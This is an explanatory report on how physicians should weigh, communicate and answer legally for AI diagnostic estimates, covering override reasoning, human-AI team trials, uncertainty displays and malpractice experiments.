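A known failure mode is a different kind of reason, because it makes the program's score less reliable but isn't evidence that the patient is healthy. If the program often mistakes surgical scars for clots and this patient has such a scar, the physician should move back towards the estimate she would have made without the program. If she would have put the chance of a clot at 20 per cent, she should still give the anticoagulant. She should also move back towards her own estimate when the patient is unlike anyone in the program's training or test data.

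A patient's values can justify overriding a program even when the physician accepts its probability estimate. If the woman with chest pain dreads bleeding, she can reasonably refuse an anticoagulant that the program recommends. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes guidance from the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society under which physicians remain responsible for decisions that fit the patient's goals and preferences. A system may also be set up to pursue the wrong aim. *A Relational Framework* points out that, given the same clinical facts, a model instructed to take an insurer's perspective may favour a different outcome from one that takes the patient's.

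A physician's conviction alone is a much weaker reason to overrule the program. If she has looked at the same scan and simply feels sure the program is wrong, that feeling is already part of her own estimate, and treating it as a further reason would count it twice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, many of those decisions depended on who happened to read the scan.

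A physician's conviction should still count when it comes from evidence that the program lacked. At the bedside, she may notice that a patient looks very ill before she can say why. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the AI made radiologists less accurate in cases where, without it, they had been highly confident that a finding was absent. A hospital can test a physician's conviction by checking how often she is right when she rejects the program's flags. If 49 per cent of the flags are false, as in the chest-pain example, a physician who rejected 50 at random would be right about 25 times, so one who was right 45 times has given the hospital some reason to trust her hunches.

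### Would the AI do better alone?

If physicians combine evidence so badly, patients might be better off without their review. The JAMA viewpoint *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026) argues that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in "cognitive" tasks such as diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. It predicts that such systems will be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical uses by 2030.

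Two of its four authors have a financial stake in AI companies. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, has investments in Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The other two, Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, come from the University of Pennsylvania. Emanuel is also a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*.

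Their main evidence about teams is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where people did better than the AI, and worsened them where the AI did better. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that, on average, teams did slightly worse than the better of the two partners (by 0.23 standard deviations), but they beat people working alone in 85 per cent of studies, by an average of 0.64. A hospital that compares AI-assisted physicians with its present care will therefore probably see an improvement, even if AI alone would have done better still.

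The AMA, which represents physicians and so has a stake in the question, rejects the conclusion. Its policy calls for AI to be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he also objected that several of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some contradict the viewpoint. Emanuel replied that the prediction is about AI four years from now.

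Whyte is right about the simulations, as the viewpoint concedes. Some of the comparisons also put physicians at a disadvantage. In one, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The evidence is stronger for narrow tasks. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

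The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often beat physicians when someone has already selected the relevant facts. But patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which language models diagnosed much less accurately from laypeople's descriptions of a case than from a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply, in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, that the laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of my life" could become a bad headache. They point instead to a study in which specialists judged a Google system better than physicians at drawing out patients' complaints, though the patients were actors.

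Their best evidence comes from 461 real online visits in which an AI questioned the patients and recommended treatments. Reviewers rated its recommendations above those of physicians who could see what the AI had recommended. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and that eight authors worked for K Health, the company behind the study. In over half of the cases where the AI and the physician differed, the reviewers strongly disagreed with one another.

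Trials of language models suggest that how physicians use AI matters a great deal. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent on written cases with a language model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring with 70 other physicians, but instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the physician's, point out where the two differed and criticise each diagnosis.

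| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the AI alone and physicians with AI was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show that they are equal. The 75 per cent is also the physician-first group's score before it saw the AI's analysis, so some of that group's gain may come from having a second look. After using the AI, physicians in this group improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 36 per cent of cases and made them worse in 8 per cent. The better workflow removed most of the gap found in 2024, but it didn't put physicians ahead of the model.

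TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports on a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9 points higher on treatment decisions than physicians using GPT-4, and 41 points higher than GPT-4 alone. Nearly the whole difference therefore came from the newer model, and the physicians made little difference to GPT-4's score, although the study is sometimes read as a defeat for physicians with AI.

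Physicians do add something in other tasks. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for invented cases. They gave high marks for medical validity to 85 per cent of the AI drafts revised by physicians, 65 per cent of the texts by physicians alone and 53 per cent of those by AI alone. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled the available studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that physicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone, though they call the evidence highly uncertain.

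A hospital can also divide cases between AI and physicians instead of relying on AI alone or having a physician review every output. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which chest X-rays should go to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist with the AI's probabilities. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. Many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if radiologists correctly combined its probabilities with their own assessments. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the same division would suit language models.

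## How should confidence be put to physicians and patients?

A program that estimates a 46 per cent chance of a blood clot can display the estimate as "46%", "possible embolism", "46 of 100 patients like this one", a range from 35 to 57 per cent, or an orange light. People read these displays differently and may act on them differently.

### Words and numbers

Scan reports and language models often express probability in words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public interprets such words or whether people prefer numbers.

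| Word | Average reading | Range of individual readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0–85% |
| Common | 59% | 10–100% |
| Probable | 70% | 20–100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20–100% |

The ranges come from only four studies, and a few careless answers could stretch them. But the averages also differ between samples, with "common" ranging from 34 per cent in one to 71 per cent in another. These differences can affect treatment. A physician may mean 5 per cent when she tells a patient that a clot is "unlikely", but the average listener takes the word to mean 18 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent threshold for an anticoagulant.

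People misread words for probability even when the words have official definitions. On European drug labels, a "rare" side effect is one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, so the average reader overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which giving readers a table of definitions reduced such misreadings only slightly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that each person tends to read a word like "likely" consistently, but one may take it to mean at least 50 per cent and another at least 75. A physician can therefore learn what a colleague means by the word, but a patient who hears it only once has no chance to.

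*Verbal probabilities* compared how people interpret probability phrases with a scale that US intelligence analysts use. The two matched almost perfectly for "roughly even chance" but less well for "likely" and "unlikely".

Andreadis and colleagues found 12 samples on preferences, and in 10 of them most people wanted numbers, alone or with words. In a later review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues call the evidence on preferences weak. A better reason to use numbers is that people misread words such as "likely". Andreadis and colleagues left out health professionals, so their review can't show whether physicians agree more closely than lay people on what such words mean.

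### Frequencies and intervals

Anyone who states a probability should also say which group it applies to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids, criticises "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify who is at risk. It recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". Specifying the group matters even more for an AI score, because the same score can correspond to a probability of 80 per cent in one clinic and 46 per cent in another.

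According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, people consistently understand "X out of 100 people like you" more easily than a percentage. It also recommends icon arrays, which show 100 small figures with the affected ones highlighted. *Evidence-based risk communication*, a systematic review, is more cautious, concluding that visual aids and absolute risks can help patients but that the studies differ too much to establish a best format. It also warns that the "number needed to treat", the number of patients who must take a drug for one to benefit, can reduce patients' understanding. Frequencies are therefore a sensible default, but a physician still has to choose their form carefully, because Ancker and colleagues found that writing a risk as "1 in X", or drawing only the affected figures, changes how people perceive it.

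One doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted "shades of confidence", perhaps with confidence intervals, and three participants wanted colour coding. Clinicians in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* found the AUROC hard to apply to their work and were more comfortable with false positives and false negatives.

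People who want an interval may still be unable to read it. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed 16 ward managers and nurses forecasts of staffing needs, with shaded bands for the 95 per cent intervals and a button that explained them. On a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right days, the staff averaged 0.94 when asked which days needed action. They averaged only 0.38 when asked on which days the forecast of care demand was least uncertain, and 0.31 when asked on which days the forecast of absences was most uncertain. The bands also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. The study is small and not about diagnosis, and comparing bands across many days may be harder than reading one patient's interval. But it suggests that hospital staff may not understand a shaded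 band even when an explanation is provided.

### A trial of updated probabilities

A planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) will test showing clinicians intervals, and also combining the AI's evidence with their own estimates. According to UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, about 100 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants will each assess eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will estimate the probability of each of five diagnoses from the history alone, then see a simulated AI output, which will be deliberately misleading in half the cases. Some outputs will give the AI's own probability, while others will update the clinician's estimate with the AI's evidence. Half of the outputs of each type will include a 95 per cent interval.

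For the woman with chest pain, the updated display would show the physician 51 per cent after a flag. This spares the physician the calculation that radiologists did badly in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. The same evidence is also less likely to be counted twice, because the first estimate rests only on the history.

The danger is that the computer gives misleading evidence its full weight, whereas those radiologists heavily discounted the AI's evidence. A physician may also find it harder to reject a figure that includes her own estimate. The misleading cases should show whether this happens, although the planners chose the sample size to detect the two formats' overall effects, not their effects on these cases. As of May 2026, the trial had not begun recruiting.

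### "I'm not sure, but"

A language model can also express doubt in a sentence. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 members of the US public eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. For some, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". An asterisk marks a significant difference from the AI without hedges.

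| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

First-person hedges made people more accurate, but people without any AI did at least as well, partly because the AI was so often wrong. Its unhedged answers raised accuracy from 78 to 89 per cent when they were right and cut it from 65 to 33 per cent when they were wrong.

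The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was wrong. It could help only by making people more careful, which is worthwhile when half the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedges would reduce overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 74 per cent of the time. That figure is rough because only 92 people saw first-person hedges, but it is a reason not to add "I'm not sure" to every answer from an accurate system.

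Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. They did so 4 per cent of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 per cent for "I'm quite sure it's". All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 readers per phrase.

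In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Models also can't yet be trusted to hedge when they should. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which the models hedged rarely and inconsistently, and were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. Patients with frightening symptoms may therefore be told less about uncertainty.

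### Doubt about an answer or a single claim

A language model's confidence can vary from one sentence to the next, so developers have begun to show uncertainty for individual parts of an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this on 192 members of the US public with no medical occupation. The study used eight medical questions but was not clinical. One group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with an uncertainty value for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

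Showing people more detail about the AI's uncertainty did not make them more careful. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no information about uncertainty (73 per cent against 67 per cent). Those who saw a figure for each step opened the AI's links for 32 per cent of questions instead of 56 per cent, and searched the web less. They also became less sure of their own answers. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 per cent in all four groups, with no significant differences.

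Villavicencio and colleagues measured uncertainty differently at each level, so their results may reflect the method as well as the level of detail. The word shading came from token probabilities, which can be high for most of a long medical term even when the diagnosis is wrong. A physician would be wrong to read unshaded words as verified facts.

An AI's uncertainty can also be shown on the image itself. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas. Seeing the AI's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still caught the bad outlines. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* warns that coloured confidence maps often reflect gaps in the training data, and that physicians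 may mistake these gaps for medically complex parts of the scan. A mark showing where the AI found something is easier to check. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which such marks made physicians more accurate.

Colours raise a further problem, because someone has to choose where green becomes orange. A 46 per cent chance of a clot is high enough for an anticoagulant but too low for a clot-dissolving drug with a threshold of 50 per cent, so no single colour suits both decisions. The traffic lights in the trial by Qazi and colleagues avoided this problem by rating the advice instead of the disease.

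### Explanations for radiologists

The best evidence on how to present a language model's reasoning to physicians comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work through 20 short cases with scans, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which is now an old model.

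| Advice | Advice correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column covers cases where the explanation was wrong too. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors, but the table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation.

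The three kinds of advice also differed in accuracy, and the more accurate kinds produced larger gains. Step-by-step reasoning still did best after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant advantage in cases where all three kinds were equally right or wrong. Asking a model to reason step by step is therefore worthwhile, though part of the benefit may come from better answers rather than a better format.

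The result for ranked lists is more worrying, even though it rests on only a few wrong answers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other diseases. Conformal prediction also produces such lists, so a hospital that uses it should check whether physicians still consider diagnoses that are not listed.

### What to tell the patient

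Patients are even less able than radiologists to check an AI's reasoning. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment on skin disease in which explanations made non-experts more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Language-model explanations were especially persuasive. A patient given a fluent AI explanation may accept it whether or not it is right, so she depends on her physician to tell her how far to trust it.

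Physicians often discuss tests and risks without giving numbers. Andreadis and colleagues cite a survey in which about 35 per cent of obstetrician-gynaecologists routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests. In another, family physicians used numbers or graphics in 27 per cent of visits about cardiovascular risk.

If a physician tells a patient that 46 of 100 people with her result have a clot, the patient has the relevant error rate, because the other 54 do not. Adding that the program is "90 per cent accurate" would only confuse the patient. The physician need not always give an interval around the estimate either. Riley and colleagues want developers to provide one, but say that telling patients about the uncertainty of an estimate is difficult and not always appropriate.

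Whether a physician should mention a disagreement with the program depends on whether the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. If the physician's estimate is 30 per cent and the program's is 46, both are above the 10 per cent threshold, and the patient faces the same choice about an anticoagulant. If the physician's estimate is 5 per cent, the treatment depends on which estimate is used, so the patient should hear both figures and why they differ. This follows from the threshold model, but none of the studies above tested how patients react.

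Mentioning AI can somewhat reduce trust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people identical medical advice with different labels. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label named AI, either alone or with a physician. But lower trust isn't always harmful. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system but more accurate.

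The law sometimes requires disclosure, whatever the effect on trust. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A California law requires a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Where no such law exists, a duty to disclose may still follow from informed consent, which requires physicians to explain the risks and alternatives that matter to a patient's choice. Whether this includes explaining the use of AI is largely unsettled.

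Good practice sometimes requires more than these duties and sometimes less. A notice that "this clinic uses AI" may satisfy a disclosure law, but it doesn't help a patient decide whether to take an anticoagulant. A physician has little reason to discuss a program that only sharpens an image. She should mention a program when its output affects a choice the patient has to make.

### A message about a 46 per cent estimate

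Suppose a program scores a scan at 80 per cent in a clinic where clots are uncommon, so that the chance of a clot is really about 46 per cent. The physician's screen could read:

> The estimated probability of pulmonary embolism is 46 per cent. Of every 100 patients at this clinic with a score like this one, about 46 have a clot and 54 do not. The estimate is based only on today's scan, not on the history, examination, blood tests or earlier scans. The threshold for giving an anticoagulant is 10 per cent. If an earlier scan shows the same shadow, the estimate could fall below that threshold.

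The physician then examines the patient. The findings are mildly reassuring and halve the odds, which lowers the probability to 30 per cent. She could say:

> A computer program has checked your scan for a blood clot in the lung. Of every 100 patients here with a result like yours, about 46 have a clot and 54 don't. The program used only the scan. I've also examined you, and I think the chance is nearer 30 in 100. That is still high enough that I'd suggest a drug to stop clots growing. The drug can cause bleeding, and I'd like to know if that worries you a lot, because it could change my advice. An old scan that shows the same shadow could also change it.

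Research on risk communication gives the most support to using frequencies and naming the group they describe, although it mostly concerns risks in general, not AI estimates. Readers in *Verbal probabilities* understood "roughly an even chance" best, but they were not patients hearing about a clot.

The sentence about what the program lacked is meant to prevent the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, but no one has tested whether it does.

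The threshold and the old scan connect the estimate to a decision. In the study by Rollwagen and colleagues, staff misread the intervals but could still tell which days needed action, which indirectly supports making that connection. The old scan would have to divide the odds by nearly eight to bring 46 per cent below 10, so the clinic should name only findings strong enough to change the decision. Naming one finding might also stop physicians from looking for others, as the ranked lists seem to have done, but this too is untested.

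The screen leaves out the interval because 46 per cent is far above the threshold for an anticoagulant. It should show the interval if the physician is considering a clot-dissolving drug, whose threshold is 50 per cent.

The physician's own "30 in 100" is the least certain part. Giving it is honest and shows the patient that someone has weighed the program's result against the examination. But a patient who hears two numbers may trust neither. A clinic could test this by giving some patients both figures and others only the physician's.

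## How are physicians judged for following or overriding AI?

A physician can override a program for good reasons, explain the decision well and still be wrong. A patient who is harmed as a result may sue for *negligence*. She has to prove that the physician owed her a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of care, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused it. A physician who treats a patient owes her a duty, so the parties usually argue about breach and causation.

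Suppose a program flags a clot on the scan of the woman with chest pain. Her physician dismisses the flag and sends her home, where a larger clot leaves her disabled. To prove breach, she must show that a competent physician would not have dismissed the flag. To prove causation, she must usually show that an anticoagulant would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the drug would have helped only 30 of 100 such patients, her claim may fail even if the physician was careless. Some US states, however, compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

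### The standard of care

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) explains that a physician in the United States must provide the care that a competent physician in the same specialty would provide, given the resources available. At trial, expert witnesses for each side tell the jury what such a physician would have done.

English judges decide these cases without a jury. Under the *Bolam* test, a physician is not negligent if a responsible body of physicians would have acted the same way, but the later *Bolitho* decision lets a judge reject that body's opinion if it has no logical basis. The *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* from NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, confirms that both decisions still govern claims involving AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce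 Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the taskforce's statement, also concludes that *Bolam* still applies.

Neither standard requires the physician to be right. A physician who gives an anticoagulant to every patient with a 46 per cent chance of a clot will treat more than half of them needlessly, but is not negligent if competent physicians would do the same.

### The four cases

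Price and colleagues use the example of an AI that recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The standard dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks. The AI may be right or wrong about the best dose for her, and the physician may follow or override it. The table shows what current US doctrine implies, assuming for simplicity that only the wrong dose harms her.

| | Physician follows the AI | Physician overrides the AI |
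|---|---|---|
| AI is right | No harm, so no claim | Harm. Liability is unlikely if the physician gave the standard dose, and likely if not |
| AI is wrong | Harm. Liability is unlikely if the AI recommended the standard dose, and likely if not | No harm, so no claim |

When a patient is harmed, the physician's liability depends on whether the treatment was standard, and the AI's advice makes little difference. A physician who gives the standard dose is probably safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended an unusually high dose that would have been better for the patient. She is probably liable if the AI wrongly recommends the high dose and she gives it. This gives physicians a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, so patients don't benefit when its advice is better than standard care.

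The analysis is harder to apply to diagnosis, because even competent radiologists miss some brain bleeds. A patient whose radiologist missed one has to prove that a competent radiologist would have seen it. If a program had flagged the scan, the patient can also argue that a competent radiologist would have looked again. A flag can therefore affect what counts as competent care even if the law has no special rule for AI.

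The standard of care also changes as practice changes. Price and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec, predict that physicians will be able to cite an AI's nonstandard advice in their defense well before courts hold them liable for rejecting such advice. One reason is that US courts often protect a physician who follows a respectable minority of her peers. Once enough physicians follow an AI, that rule could protect them and would still protect colleagues who keep to the older practice.

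*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that physicians could eventually be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool. This does not yet apply to most tools. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, using medical AI is not yet customary, and failing to use it is not yet negligent.

### How few cases courts have decided

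In 2019, Price and colleagues found essentially no case law on medical AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside healthcare.

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023) is the ruling closest to the four cases. Physicians followed a heart-screening program that classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the output or reached the right decision independently. The ruling establishes that a patient can make that argument, not that the physicians were negligent.

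Mello and Guha explain why breach is hard to prove. The patient must show that the physician's decision to follow or depart from the output was unreasonable. Programs work better for some groups of patients than for others, so the physician may have had no way of knowing that the output was unreliable for this patient. A hospital that gives its physicians error rates for each group helps them use the program well, but also makes it harder for them to argue that they couldn't have known.

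Older cases suggest how courts may reason about AI. Courts have let claims proceed against practitioners who relied on an intake form that didn't ask for a complete history (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021). They have also been reluctant to reduce a physician's liability when a drug company gave inadequate warnings. By analogy, reliance on a program's output is a weak defence. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that healthcare providers remain liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

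More disputes are coming. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare* (2025) covers 31 legal cases and reported harms in which AI did work that overlapped with physicians' tasks, though these include insurers' use of AI to deny claims. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. He adds that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI.

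### Mock jurors and treatment advice

Because there are few verdicts to study, researchers have asked people to judge hypothetical cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults and based their case on the ovarian cancer example. An AI recommended either a standard dose of 900 milligrams or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 milligrams, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, and higher ratings implied less blame.

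Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The physicians stood in for the court-appointed experts whose opinions often decide German cases.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
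|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing physicians who gave the same dose is the clearest way to test whether people reward agreement with the AI. In 2020, US adults rated either dose 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it. They judged a physician who followed the AI's advice to give five times the standard dose as more reasonable than one who rejected its advice and gave the standard dose, which is the opposite of what the doctrine implies.

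By 2023, the advantage of agreement among US adults had shrunk to 0.42 points for either dose, and the difference between those two physicians was no longer significant. The two experiments recruited people differently, so attitudes to AI may not explain the whole change. Tobia and colleagues excluded a third of their participants for failing comprehension checks, but including them gave similar results.

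The German physicians were more lenient than either group of lay people. They rated the nonstandard dose as highly as the standard one when the physician had followed the AI. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups considered both the standard of care and the AI's advice, but among the physicians the evidence for an effect of the AI's advice is stronger. The physicians all came from four academic hospitals and may not judge as experienced court experts would.

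### Mock jurors and missed findings

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how people judge radiologists who miss something on a scan. They had 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and another 682 read about a missed lung cancer. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient. All figures come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

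| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, false omission rate of 1% disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, false discovery rate of 50% disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Rejecting an AI flag hurt the radiologist's defence in both cases. Having an AI make the same mistake did not significantly help her unless people also learned its error rate. Disclosing the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, eliminated the disadvantage in the brain bleed case. In the lung cancer case, the error rates shifted opinion by only 6 or 7 points. With about 136 people in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

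Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), published by Axios in November 2026, repeats the figures of 72.9 and 78.7 per cent from the 2025 experiment.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a new experiment that the same group published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The experiment gave 282 people the same brain bleed case. A 50-year-old has signs of a stroke, and the AI flags the scan, but the radiologist finds no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes the bleed worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants were first told that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge ordinarily used in such circumstances.

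When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, 106 of 142 people (74.7 per cent) found a breach. When she read it both before and after seeing the AI's output, 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) did, a difference of 22 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 11 to 33). The lower figure is close to the 56.3 per cent who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

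It isn't clear which part of the double reading helped. People may have valued the second look, or they may have valued an opinion that the radiologist formed without the machine. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, allows for both explanations. Testing a version in which she read the scan twice after seeing the flag would separate them. The radiologist contradicted the machine whether she read the scan once or twice, so AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* can't be right to suggest that a single reading may have looked like passive deference to the machine.

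### Error rates as a form of machine confidence

An error rate is a confidence score for a whole class of outputs. If a program has a false discovery rate of 50 per cent, half of the patients it flags have a bleed, so a calibrated program would give those patients an average bleed probability of 50 per cent. A jury that hears this rate learns how much confidence the flag deserved.

Juries need to know the program's error rate because they see only the overrides that ended badly. Suppose a radiologist overrides 410 flags and is right about 400 of them. Only the other ten patients have reason to sue, and in each of their cases she overrode a correct flag. Jurors can learn from the error rate that many of the program's flags are false, and they would learn even more from her own record of overrides.

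But a false discovery rate of 50 per cent doesn't by itself excuse an override, and a juror would be wrong to think it makes the flag worthless. It means that a flagged patient has an even chance of a bleed before the radiologist reads the scan. Suppose she misses 10 per cent of bleeds and correctly clears 95 per cent of scans without one, and that her errors are independent of the program's. Her negative reading divides the odds by 9.5, which leaves a probability of about 10 per cent. That may be far too high to give a drug that makes bleeding worse.

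The false omission rate, the share of negative outputs that are wrong, is just as easy to misread. If only 2 per cent of scans show a bleed, a program that misses half of all bleeds has a false omission rate of about 1 per cent. Jurors who see only that rate may think the program is excellent and conclude that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. To judge whether it was, they need the program's sensitivity, preferably for bleeds of that size.

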